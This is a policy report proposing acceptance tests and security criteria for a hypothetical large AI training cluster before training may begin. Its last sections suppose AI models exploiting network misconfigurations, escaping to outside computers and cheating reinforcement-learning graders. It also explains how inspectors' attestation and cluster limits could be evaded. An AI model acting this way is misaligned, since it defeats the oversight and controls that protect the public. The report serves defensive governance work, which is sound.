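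Testing the model at the end of the training run is not fully sufficient either, because the software that developers build around the model and the computing power they use to run it can change afterwards. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from these two sources as well as from the model itself.

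The criteria can support a more modest claim, that if the run produces a dangerous ability, the weights will stay inside and the developer will discover the ability before anyone outside uses the model. Keeping the weights inside depends largely on physical facts and configuration. Discovering the ability in time depends on procedures, and the developer would need hold points during the run to make that part of the claim credible. This gives the public less than a promise that the run is safe, and an official who signs the acceptance should not describe it as such a promise. The NRC's 2002 decision includes a similar caution that permission to operate a reactor is not a finding that the company complies with every requirement of its licence.

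### Precise rules and broad principles

A criterion can be an exact rule or a broader principle. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit, which is a rule, with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed", which is a principle. Drivers know in advance what a rule allows, and the police can enforce it easily. But someone has to know the right speed before writing it down, and the number may become outdated. A principle lasts longer and leaves more of the thinking to the people it governs, but it leads to arguments about whether they complied.

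They recommend starting mostly with principles for advanced AI, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges. They would make a requirement highly specific only if regulators understand the risk and know which behaviour would reduce it. On that basis, they would already be quite specific about the information companies must report. They would make requirements for security controls moderately specific, because experts had managed to draft fairly detailed guidance. They would keep requirements for auditing training data and testing models abstract, in the case of testing partly because the best way to draw out hidden abilities differs from model to model, and a model's developer usually knows most about it. Their ordering broadly agrees with the grades of checkability above.

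Schuett and colleagues assume that competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, and they admit that this could favour either broad principles or detailed rules. A company that puts profit first may interpret a broad principle to suit itself, or pass a precise test while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and companies still found them too burdensome.

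Principles alone are not enough to decide whether a facility may operate, because a principle like "Alder Creek should be secure" sets no threshold for passing. One compromise is to put the principle in law and have the developer propose exact criteria for each run, with a safety case arguing that the criteria satisfy the principle. The regulator would approve the criteria before the inspection. This fits Schuett and colleagues' view that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The danger is that a regulator without enough expertise will approve whatever criteria the developer finds easy to pass. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up that expertise urgently, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

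Even an expert regulator can end up relying on the wrong measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines laws that use a measurable proxy for their real aim, where the proxy later stops serving that aim. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of supercomputers to keep adversaries from using them to help design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to raise the limit repeatedly, until it reached 85,000 million in 2000. By then, buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

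Limits on training FLOP carry the same risk. *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) objects that compute is a flawed proxy for risk, partly because small models can do harm in sensitive settings. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute as a way to select models for closer attention, but concedes that it would be foolish to use size alone to decide whether a company may release a model. The two positions are compatible if FLOP determines which runs need acceptance and other criteria determine whether they pass. Even then, better training methods will let developers get the same abilities from smaller runs, which is why *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) recommends that every threshold come with a way to update it.

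*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing down the purpose of a number in a law next to the number itself, and regularly reviewing whether the number still serves that purpose. Acceptance criteria can use the same simple precaution. At Alder Creek, the entry for outgoing traffic would state that the limit exists to prevent a usable copy of the weights from leaving within 90 days. If engineers later halve the compressed file's size, anyone who reads the entry can see that the limit must fall to 0.25 megabits.

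## The acceptance tests that large clusters already undergo

Alder Creek would have to pass hundreds of tests even if no government required them. Its accelerators alone cost about $3 billion at 2025 H100 prices, and the provider wants proof that the building and the machines work before it makes the final payments. The provider's engineers first test the building, power and cooling, which is called commissioning, and then run separate acceptance tests on the cluster.

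### Commissioning the building

*Commissioning and Performance Validation*, guidance from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, divides the commissioning of AI data centres into five levels. The faults in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | What engineers do | A fault they might catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Factory testing | Test equipment such as generators and chillers before it ships. | A generator stalls at its rated load. |
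| 2. Delivery and installation | Check that the equipment has arrived and that workers have installed it properly. | A pump has the wrong motor. |
| 3. Pre-functional checks | Check that each component is ready to operate. | A wiring error makes a pump turn backwards. |
| 4. Functional testing | Run each complete system under various conditions. | A cooling system copes at half load but overheats at full load. |
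| 5. Integrated systems testing | Run all the systems together, including through staged failures. | The batteries run out before the generators take over. |

In the best-known Level 5 test, engineers connect large electric heaters, called load banks, that draw as much power as the servers will, and then simulate a utility failure. Wicks's *Data Center Commissioning* gives the expected sequence: the batteries carry the load while the generators start and take over. Suppose the batteries last five minutes and the generators start in 20 seconds, but someone has set the transfer switch to wait six minutes. Every component would pass its own test, but the hall would lose power when the batteries ran out.

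Data centres get more of this testing than ordinary buildings. *Beyond Traditional*, an article in the facilities-management magazine FMJ, lists additions such as scripted failures, witnesses from several parties and explicit gates between stages. Mission Critical's *Commissioning at the Hyperscale Level* says that engineers must verify every part of the design, not just a sample as a less strict process might, and document every test and retest.

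The gates are hold points. ASHRAE lets engineers use preliminary reports written on site, because waiting for formal ones slows the work. But it says someone has to receive and review the report before anyone moves on, even if they have heard that the test is finished.

Commissioning comes last, so earlier delays reduce the time left for it. ASHRAE describes builders who start with partly finished designs and then shorten testing to meet a delivery date. It warns particularly against rushing the cleaning of liquid-cooling pipes, because dirt can clog the metal plates that cool the chips. The same pressure would apply to a government hold point at the end of construction, when each day of delay costs the owner most.

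### Accepting a supercomputer

AI companies publish much less about their acceptance tests than the American national laboratories do. The laboratories buy machines with similar accelerators and networks, and their contracts and results are the best public evidence.

OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, asks bidders for its next large machine to propose a series of payments, each with criteria attached. Nine to twelve months before delivery, OLCF and the supplier review the performance targets and turn them into requirements. Under UCAR's *Acceptance Criteria and Testing* (2021), a contract document from an American atmospheric research organisation, the buyer pays nothing for corrections to a rejected machine and may charge the supplier for the retest.

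A sample plan in NERSC's *RFP Technical Requirements Document* (2024) sets out the tests for a new supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

| Stage | Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Run the machine for 72 hours under constant load. Disconnect cables, cut power to subsystems or fit parts known to be bad. | The machine stays available, and all backup mechanisms work. |
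| System | Switch everything off and start it again, twice. | The machine is ready for work within the required time, and nobody has to intervene. |
| Resilience | Shut components down, both gently and abruptly, while large programs run. | The machine keeps working correctly and recovers. Engineers record any lost data and the recovery time. |
| Performance | Run every benchmark at least five times. | Every answer is correct, and every result meets the supplier's commitment. |
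| Availability | Operate the machine for 30 consecutive days, with real users. | The machine meets the required availability, with no upgrades in the last seven days of the test and no critical bugs open in the seven days before it. |

The supplier also repeats the factory tests after installation. The plan aims to finish acceptance in 60 days, but the full process of preparing a machine can take far longer. OLCF spent a year testing its Summit supercomputer against hundreds of requirements. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is closer to Alder Creek in size, with 63,744 GPUs (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, *Aurora*, 2025). Engineers installed its last server in June 2023, according to Argonne's computing facility, ALCF, and were still preparing the machine at the end of 2024 for deployment in January 2025.

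Argonne has published unusually full results for Polaris, a smaller machine with 2,240 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 560 nodes (servers). *Polaris and Acceptance Testing* (Homerding, Lenard and colleagues) reports that the machine had to run for 21 consecutive days with at least 95% availability and 90% utilisation. It also had to go at least 24 hours without a failure caused by the system itself. Availability is the share of scheduled node-hours in which the nodes were working. If Argonne scheduled no maintenance during the 21 days, the 95% threshold allowed the equivalent of about 25 hours of downtime for the whole machine. Polaris achieved 99.7%, equivalent to about an hour and a half of downtime.

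Argonne ran 99,381 jobs, of which 146 failed. The rate is very low largely because many of the jobs were small. In the breakdown by program, single-node benchmarks failed 3 times in 62,307 runs. The scientific and machine-learning applications, many of which used several nodes at once, failed 84 times in 28,104 runs, about 60 times as often. A large training run is more like these applications.

Argonne accepted Polaris even though some tests went badly. Restarting the whole machine took longer than the limit. One physics program ran 10% below its target after engineers moved part of its work from the GPUs to the CPUs. Argonne also had too few network cables to use more than 36 of the 50 machines that linked Polaris to its storage, so it lowered the expected storage speed in proportion.

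Frontier, at Oak Ridge, shows why acceptance tests have to use the whole machine. It set a world speed record in May 2022, and OLCF planned to complete acceptance that September. In October, insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022) reported that it was still unstable on very demanding jobs and that some of the problems involved its GPUs. The program director replied that such trouble was typical for a machine of that size. According to ORNL's *OLCF teams fine tune Frontier science* (2023), Frontier did not fully open to scientists until 2023.

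Holmen, Grete and Melesse Vergara examined one such problem in *Early Experiences on the OLCF Frontier System with AthenaPK and Parthenon-Hydro*. In an astrophysics simulation on 512 nodes, some steps took more than 100 times as long as expected. The slowdowns became more likely as the simulation used more nodes, so an engineer who tested eight nodes at a time could easily have missed them. The team found strong signs that the program was putting too many messages on the network at once, and it ran steadily after they changed how it grouped its data.

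### Tests that matter most for AI training

Burn-in means running new hardware under heavy load for hours or days so that weak parts fail before anyone depends on them. OLCF requires suppliers to do this before delivery so that fewer parts arrive not working or fail soon afterwards.

Engineers also compare the cabling with the plan. Aurora's network has more than 300,000 ports, too many to check by eye, but software can query each switch to identify what is at the far end of each active cable and list any differences from the plan. Two swapped cables may still carry data, but by a longer route that slows every job using it.

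Network speed needs its own test because the accelerators in a training run constantly exchange results. Groups of them work on different batches of text, then average their proposed changes to the model before the next step. Engineers call this kind of exchange a collective operation. The whole group has to wait for its slowest connection, so one bad cable can hold up thousands of chips.

Engineers can calculate roughly how fast the network should be. Each Polaris node had two connections of 100 gigabits per second, so the 560 nodes could in theory send 14 terabytes per second between them, and Argonne measured 13.7. The speed of collective operations depends more on how the work is arranged across the nodes. On 128 Frontier nodes, Holmen and colleagues cut the share of a program's time spent on one such operation from 18.4% to 4.1% by changing which part of the program ran on which node.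 Engineers who set a pass value for a collective operation therefore have to specify the arrangement as well.

The last test is a trial training job, in which engineers check that the cluster trains at the promised speed, gets the same results as a machine they trust, and can resume from a checkpoint after a failure. Polaris's tests included a deep-learning program that removes background particles from images made by a physics detector. The program failed to run correctly on 512 nodes and ran slower on fewer nodes than Argonne had projected.

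A trial job is itself a training run, so a rule against training before acceptance would forbid one of the tests needed for acceptance. At Alder Creek, a trial job would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours. One solution is to run the full-scale trial on random text, which gives the chips and network nearly the same work but doesn't produce a useful model. Engineers could then check the results on real text with a much smaller job.

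### A criterion with numbers

Training a model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, so a simple test of an accelerator is to time a standard multiplication. Argonne ran a version of this test on Polaris for which each A100 GPU has a theoretical peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second. The GPUs averaged 19.3 trillion, and every node exceeded 95% of the peak.

An inspector could use this to require every accelerator to reach at least 95% of 19.5 trillion operations per second, or about 18.5 trillion, on that program. The number of operations is known in advance, so measuring the rate only requires recording the time. Both sides have agreed on the workload, so the supplier can't substitute an easier program. The 5% tolerance allows for small differences between chips.

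The result is also repeatable. During the 21-day stability test, Argonne ran this multiplication and a lower-precision version 16,404 times in total. It counted a run as a failure if the speed was more than about 5% below target, and none failed.

It is easiest for the buyer and vendor to agree on the workload before the sale. *Application-Driven Exascale* (2024) describes how bidders for JUPITER, a European supercomputer, ran a set of benchmarks and committed to the results. The buyer planned to use the same benchmarks at acceptance and to rerun them later, for example after maintenance.

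### What the buyer's tests leave out

All of these tests are meant to protect the buyer's money and uptime. A training course from BCxA (2025), an American association of commissioning firms, justifies commissioning by the cost of lost servers, data and revenue. The tests can miss theft and misuse because neither slows a cluster down. Alder Creek could pass every test in NERSC's plan while an employee copied a model's weights, and it would run undeclared jobs as reliably as declared ones.

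Some of the tests touch on security. Argonne's plan for Polaris included scanning for serious known vulnerabilities and comparing the installed firmware with the versions the supplier provided. These checks can reveal outdated software on a server but not a dishonest administrator. Argonne also confirmed that everything on the parts list was present. A regulator would also want to confirm that there was no unlisted equipment, since an extra rack of accelerators could be used for an undeclared run.

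The buyer can also waive a test. Argonne did so for Polaris because it wanted the machine in service and could tolerate a slow restart. That was a reasonable decision about its own machine, but waiving a failed test of the limit on outgoing traffic at Alder Creek would expose other people to much of the risk.

Acceptance does not always come before use. OLCF withheld some allocations of computer time on Frontier until it had formally accepted the machine. But NERSC's 30-day test requires real users, and *El Capitan System Readiness* reports that a supercomputer at another American laboratory had its first users before the laboratory accepted it in October 2024. Early use is harmless if the only danger is that a job crashes. A government hold point for AI training would have to come before anyone outside the test team can start a job.

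### How a regulator could use the tests

A regulator could use the parts list, firmware versions, cable map and speed measurements to answer many of its questions about what is in the building. The speed measurements are particularly useful because a cluster's speed limits the size of the training run it can complete in a given time. But the regulator must ask for speeds measured in the arithmetic used for AI training. An A100 that performs 19.5 trillion operations per second in the high-precision arithmetic of the Polaris test has a peak of 312 trillion in a format common in AI training. An inspector who used the first figure would underestimate the largest possible run by a factor of 16.

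Records from a sale are fairly trustworthy because the seller wants to report a high speed and the buyer wants to catch any exaggeration. That protection disappears if a company makes its own accelerators. An owner facing a legal limit on computation also has a reason to understate the speed, so an inspector should repeat some of the measurements on randomly chosen accelerators.

The inspector should ask for the original logs as well as the summary. Homerding and colleagues report 146 failed jobs for Polaris, but their breakdown by cause covers only 87. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the two figures counting different jobs, but the published totals aren't enough to tell. Argonne's testing system kept the output of each failed job, and Argonne gave the suppliers read-only accounts to view the records. A regulator could have the same kind of account and copy the results as they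 arrive.

The regulator could also add its own checks to tests the owner has already scheduled. NERSC's plan allows the buyer to send observers to the factory and to follow the tests remotely, and a contract could extend both rights to an inspector. While the cluster is off between cold starts, the inspector could check serial numbers without interrupting any work. When it starts again, the inspector could confirm that the limit on outgoing traffic is in force before the first job runs.

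Level 5 offers an inspector the best opportunity, because engineers deliberately disrupt the building while it contains no valuable model. Wicks lists security systems among those whose automatic responses the engineers verify, and a fire alarm among the events they simulate. The owner mainly wants to know that people can get out. An inspector at the same test could check whether the doors that unlock also let people in, and whether the cameras keep recording when the power fails.

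These opportunities are brief, and builders are splitting them into several shorter ones. ASHRAE advises builders of AI data centres to consider handing over equipment in smaller blocks so that testing can start sooner. If Alder Creek's provider began using the first 10,000 accelerators while workers were still installing the rest, that block could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days. The regulator would need to inspect each block before its first job and recheck the links between blocks whenever the provider added another.

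## Writing criteria for a facility's hardware and security

There is no finished standard from which a regulator could copy Alder Creek's security criteria. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, concludes that none exists. But several partial standards are available, and some of their provisions would make good tests.

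### The standards available

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre's computing systems into four zones. Training happens in the computing zone, and the storage zone holds the data and checkpoints. The access zone connects them to the outside world. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor everything else.

The draft then lists threats, including tampered parts, dishonest employees, weak barriers between customers who share machines, and the long-distance links that let several sites train one model. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the possible insiders. They rank attacks on firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system, among the most serious threats, because malicious firmware can survive replacing the disk and reinstalling the operating system.

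The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project, so a regulator who relied on it alone would have no criteria for any of these. NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. NIST's publication record for Guo and Tomlinson lists no other version, and none seems to have appeared since. Private companies do not have to follow the draft, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that earlier NIST guidance has become a condition of government contracts.

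NIST published a final security document for supercomputers, SP 800-234, in May 2026. This overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) started from NIST's moderate set of controls and adapted 60 of them to suit machines that must run fast. The details below come from the earlier draft, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025).

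*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recommends starting from NIST's stricter, high-impact set instead. Its main finding is that the common standards were not designed for AI training. For example, security staff usually inspect traffic as it enters and leaves a building, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators, in volumes too great for ordinary inspection tools. The standards also include too little guidance on checkpoints, which a thief could use as portable copies of the model.

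The European standards body ETSI published security requirements for AI computing platforms in June 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). They include secure boot, which checks a machine's software for tampering before it starts.

None of these documents specifies which attackers Alder Creek must withstand. RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale of security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and Level 5 should stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

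*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the first version of a standard for Level 5 and contains 43 controls. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan, and the target is for facilities to reach Level 5 in 2028 or 2029. A facility opening now could adopt parts of the standard but could hardly claim to have reached that level. Work on lower levels is also under way. The programme of NIST's July workshop (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for Level 3 and on a government framework for AI data centre security.

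### Which provisions an inspector could test

Much of this material is advice, with nothing for an inspector to pass or fail.

| Provision | Source | Could an inspector test it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Only administrators can enter the management zone. | NIST, 2025 draft overlay | Yes, by trying to log in from a user's account. |
| Operators clear an accelerator's memory before its next user gets it. | NIST, 2025 draft overlay | Yes, by leaving a known pattern in the memory and looking for it afterwards. |
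| Nobody can log in remotely to an account with full control of a machine. | ETSI, in Help Net Security | Yes, by trying. |
| Operators can limit the speed of data gateways. | Guo and Tomlinson | Only after someone chooses a limit. |
| Checkpoint storage has strong access controls. | Foundation for American Innovation | Only after someone lists who may have access. |
| Operators assume that break-ins will happen and verify every request ("zero trust"). | Guo and Tomlinson | No. This is a way of designing a system. |

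Even the testable provisions need adapting. They are written for an operator who wants to keep attackers out, but an acceptance inspector also has to consider that the operator may be hiding something. The draft overlay suggests that scanning one machine for vulnerabilities may be enough when many are identical. This saves an honest owner a lot of time, but a dishonest owner of Alder Creek could prepare one clean server for the scan and put forbidden software on the other 12,499.

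### Six sample criteria for Alder Creek

The criteria below are illustrative and follow the three-column format of a nuclear ITAAC table. Nobody has proposed them for a real facility, and the numbers suit only Alder Creek.

| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator inventory: the cluster contains the 100,000 declared accelerators and no others. | With all jobs stopped, ask every accelerator for a signed identity report. Search every room that has power and a network connection. | The identities match the declared list exactly, and the search finds no unlisted accelerator. |
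| Network boundary: data leave the cluster only through declared gateways, and only slowly. | Trace every cable that crosses the boundary. For 24 hours, try to send data out as fast as possible, to permitted and forbidden addresses. | There are no undeclared cables. At most 5.4 gigabytes leave in the 24 hours, and nothing reaches a forbidden address. |
| Firmware identity: every device that can control a server runs approved firmware. | Restart the cluster. Ask each accelerator, management controller, network card and switch for a signed firmware report. | Every device answers, and every reported version is on the approved list. |
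| Physical access: nobody can enter a hall alone or carry storage media out. | Testers whom the guards do not know attempt 30 entries and try to carry out 30 memory cards, across all shifts. | No tester gets in alone, and the guards find every card. |
| Separate management systems: programs run by users or by a model cannot reach the systems that control the servers. | From an ordinary job on every server, try to connect to every management address. Then try to connect from one management controller to the others. | No connection succeeds. |
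| Emergency stop: one authorised person can stop every job within 60 seconds. | Give the order five times during a full-size trial job, without warning the operators. In two of the trials, first disable the software that normally schedules jobs. | Each time, outside connections close within 1 second, all accelerators stop within 60 seconds, and none restarts without new approval. |

### How attestation works

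The inventory and firmware criteria both depend on attestation, in which a device sends a signed report about itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic steps. At Alder Creek, these steps could work as follows, with a random number added so that nobody can replay an old report.

1. A security module inside the accelerator creates two matching keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the inspector gets the public key in advance from the manufacturer.
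2. When the chip starts, a small component that nobody can alter, called the root of trust, calculates a fingerprint of the firmware. This is a short number that changes if anyone changes even one character of the firmware.
3. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key.
5. The inspector's computer checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and looks up the fingerprint on the approved list.

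If every check succeeds, the inspector knows that something holding that chip's private key produced the report moments ago. Without the key, an operator cannot pass off an undeclared chip as a declared one by copying its serial number, or invent reports for chips that are somewhere else.

A valid signature could come from someone who has extracted the chip's key. It also doesn't show where the chip is, because a computer at Alder Creek could pass the inspector's query to a genuine accelerator in another building and send back the answer. Attestation doesn't reveal chips that nobody queries. The inventory test therefore includes a search of the rooms, and inspectors would have to match some of the signed identities to chips they can see.

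The inventory criterion allows no missing or extra accelerators because even 1% of the cluster could complete three runs at the draft treaty's ceiling in 90 days. Missing accelerators matter too, since they may be working elsewhere. A broken accelerator that cannot respond would fail the test, so the provider would have to replace it or remove it from the declared list beforehand. The test takes place with all jobs stopped because NIST warns in the draft overlay that scanning a busy supercomputer from outside can slow it down or give wrong results.

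A facility with a perfect inventory could still train any model on the accelerators it declared. It might also have undeclared accelerators in a building next door that inspectors have no right to search.

The approved list names exact firmware versions, so it has to change whenever the provider installs an update. A weaker criterion would require only that the manufacturer had signed each version, which secure boot can enforce by refusing to start unsigned firmware. But manufacturers also signed old versions in which researchers have since found serious flaws, and an attacker could reinstall one.

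The firmware criterion covers other parts of the server as well as the accelerators, because an attacker who controls those parts can often work around an accelerator running approved firmware. Even if every fingerprint is correct, approved firmware can contain an undiscovered flaw or a back door that someone at the manufacturer added. The fingerprint also reflects the firmware only as it was when the device started, so it may not change if an attacker later alters the running copy in memory.

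Attestation already works on single devices. O'Gara and colleagues list secure boot and protected areas inside processors among the features that chips already have, and Nvidia's H100 can encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor. Using the same methods across many connected accelerators was still an open research question when they wrote. Chip makers also generally exclude attacks by someone with physical access from their security guarantees. This is a serious gap because the provider whose claims the inspector is checking has the chips in its own building. Attestation would catch careless operators and make cheating more expensive, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it alone against a state or a company with a good hardware laboratory.

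### The network boundary

The pass value of 5.4 gigabytes a day is equivalent to the anti-theft limit of 0.5 megabits per second. Over 90 days it adds up to 486 gigabytes, just short of the 500 gigabytes in a compressed copy of Alder Creek's weights. The limit has to apply to the whole cluster. If each of four gateways had its own limit of 0.5 megabits per second, a thief using all four could take a full copy in about 23 days.

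The same limit makes it hard for Alder Creek to join a larger training run with other sites. With ordinary training methods, the sites would have to exchange updates to every weight at each step. Sending one full set of updates for a trillion-weight model would take about a year.

Inspectors should measure the traffic with their own equipment, outside the gateway, because software that the provider controls could report a false figure. How the provider enforces the limit also matters, because a software setting is easy to undo. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on bandwidth around the area that holds the weights, which somebody would have to rebuild on site to change it.

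A speed limit does not stop small files from leaving. At 0.5 megabits per second, ten megabytes of secret training code would leave in under three minutes, and a model would need about two seconds to send out a short program that attacks another computer. Only the list of permitted addresses can block these transfers.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on AI incidents on 16 October 2026. They advise letting AI agents connect only to listed addresses, through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the agencies' term.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies want operators to expect AI agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

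In a boundary test, an inspector who tries 50 obvious ways out and finds them all closed may still miss one that the model discovers during training. The agencies recommend testing controls with AI systems as well as people, but using AI only where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems. Using AI would improve the test at Alder Creek, but the result would still depend on how good that AI was at finding gaps, and the model in training may be better at it.

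### Management systems

Each of Alder Creek's 12,500 servers has a management controller, a small separate computer on its motherboard. Administrators can use it to switch the server off, change its start-up settings or install firmware, even when the operating system isn't running. An attacker who gained control of the management network, which connects these controllers, could use them to spread from server to server. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore recommends treating this network as one of the most sensitive in the building.

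The draft overlay recommends that administrators connect to the management zone by routes that users do not share, on either physically separate networks or virtual ones. A virtual network uses the same cables as other traffic and relies on software settings to keep the data apart. Separate cables would be better for acceptance because inspectors can trace them and nobody can merge the two networks by mistyping a setting.

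An attacker may need only one open connection, so the pass value is zero open connections. The provider would struggle to rig the test because the inspector's program runs as an ordinary job on every server, so the provider can't pass by preparing a few good servers in advance.

The test can still miss a route inside the server. In many servers, the operating system can communicate with the management controller directly through the motherboard, so a program that took full control of a server could attack its controller without using the network. The last part of the test, which tries to connect from one controller to the others, shows whether the attacker could then spread to them. The management systems will also accept commands from an attacker who takes over an administrator's laptop, even if every connection in the test failed as it should.

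### Physical access

Alder Creek's compressed weights would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Testers should try to carry cards that small out of the facility, because guards who can find a disk drive may miss them.

Thirty successful searches are limited evidence that the guards rarely miss a card. If they missed one card in ten, they would have about a 4% chance of finding all 30, but if they missed one in fifty, they would find all 30 more than half the time. A regulator who wanted stronger evidence would have to require many more searches. Surprise makes the result hard to fake, because guards who know a test is under way will search more carefully than usual.

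Thiergart and colleagues borrow their requirements for the building from US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Under *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, which rules apply depends on whether the facility must prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also other threats, such as sabotage. These rules are among the most testable provisions available, but inspectors would have to check some of them before builders close up the walls.

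Even if a facility meets all of these criteria, an employee with authorised access to the hall could still steal its model. Requiring people to work in pairs helps unless both are dishonest. Electronic equipment also gives off signals from which a skilled spy may recover data without entering the building. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data centre standards outside classified sites rarely include enough protection against this.

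### Stopping every job

The right time limit for the emergency stop depends on the hazard. In 60 seconds, Alder Creek performs about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of its planned pretraining run. If the only hazard were an oversized run, the operators could safely take an hour. But a model that has got into someone else's computer can do damage in seconds, so the criterion requires the outside connections to close first, within one second.

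Cutting the power would be the simplest way to stop the accelerators, but it would erase their memory. Under the October guidance, operators should preserve the model's weights and environment as far as an investigation requires. A good stop procedure would therefore halt the jobs but leave the machines on.

A control-room screen can show that a job has stopped while some of it is still running. The site's electricity meter readings are much harder to fake, since demand drops suddenly when 100,000 accelerators stop together. Two of the five trials take place without the normal scheduling software because an intruder or a model might disable it first.

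Even a reliable stop button only helps if someone presses it. If the engineers save a checkpoint every hour, a stop can waste up to 100,000 accelerator-hours of work, and a junior operator working at night may wait for a manager's permission. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions. The stop also doesn't affect anything the model has already started on a computer elsewhere.

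### Limiting which accelerators can work together

The six criteria rely on cable tracing and room searches to show which accelerators belong to the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues examine ways to make the hardware itself reveal or restrict its connections, which they call verifiable cluster configuration. They want this because a developer could otherwise report honestly on some accelerators and leave out the rest.

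In a fixed set, the manufacturer or an approved installer assembles accelerators into a pod. Each chip can exchange data at high speed only with others in its pod, and links outside the pod are too slow for large-scale training. The hardware shuts down if it detects a new chip or altered firmware.

A more flexible option is an adjustable cap, where each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other accelerator before exchanging data with it. Each accelerator also stores a limit on how many others it may work with, which only a trusted party such as a regulator can change. Alder Creek's accelerators, for example, might leave the factory with a limit of 1,000, which would enforce the hold point until the facility passed its acceptance and the regulator raised the limit to 100,000.

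It is unclear which equipment should enforce such limits. Nvidia and other suppliers already sell management software that shows an owner how a cluster is connected, which would be enough for a cooperative provider. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it would be secure against a provider trying to cheat. Switches and network cards are harder to tamper with, but they can detect only the devices directly connected to them.

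Each accelerator could encrypt everything it sends. An accelerator without the right key could not decrypt the data, so whoever issued the keys would decide which accelerators could work together. Encryption would also stop a thief from copying the weights by tapping a cable. Encrypting the H100's fastest links to other accelerators would probably require encryption hardware that the chip lacks, though O'Gara and colleagues thought later chips might have it. According to the draft overlay, encrypting a supercomputer's internal traffic may be impractical for now.

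Someone could cheat by compromising only a few of the accelerators. Suppose two clusters each train on half of the data. Each cluster can average its own changes to the model internally, so only the averages have to pass between the clusters, and the few compromised accelerators could carry them. A single connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer all the changes for Alder Creek's model in under three minutes. Newer training methods that need less communication would make this even easier.

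Both kinds of limit were still proposals when O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025. Nobody had shown that a regulator could change a cap remotely without creating a way for others to change it. They also asked whether anyone could securely replace a broken chip in a fixed set, which matters in a cluster where chips fail regularly. For now, a regulator could use the suppliers' management software to map the connections and check the map against the cables, but would have to trust the provider not to rewire the cluster afterwards.

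## Writing criteria for a training run

Alder Creek could meet all six facility criteria and still be used to train a model that helps people break into computer networks, so the developer's 90-day pretraining run and the reinforcement learning after it need their own criteria. The developer can decide some things before the run starts, such as who may stop it, but the model's abilities and behavior appear only during training.

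### What the developer can fix before the start

Developers use "environment" to mean a reinforcement learning task together with its tools and its grader, the program that scores the result. The criteria below, like those for the facility, are illustrative. The first two apply before pretraining, the next three before reinforcement learning, and the last before both.

| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
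|---|---|---|
| Computation: pretraining stops at 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. | Set the limit to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and start a trial job that would exceed it. | The job stops within 1% of the limit. |
| Data: the pretraining data contain nothing on an agreed list of dangerous subjects. | Compare the fingerprint of every file with the declared list. Reviewers read 3,000 documents chosen at random. | All fingerprints match, and the reviewers find no forbidden document. |
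| Environments: the model cannot earn a high score by cheating. | AI agents try to cheat in every environment. | The developer has removed or repaired every environment where an agent succeeded, and the agents fail in the repaired ones. |
| Network access: programs that the model runs have no live internet connection. | From inside trial tasks, try to contact systems outside the cluster. | No attempt succeeds. |
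| Monitoring: software reviews everything the model does with tools and alerts a person to serious violations. | Stage 300 violations at random times in trial tasks. Leave some of the alerts unanswered. | All 300 raise an alert, and every task with an unanswered alert pauses after 30 minutes. |
| Authority to stop: any one of three named people can stop the run. | Each of them gives the order without warning during a trial job. | The job stops every time, and nobody can restart it without a signed release. |

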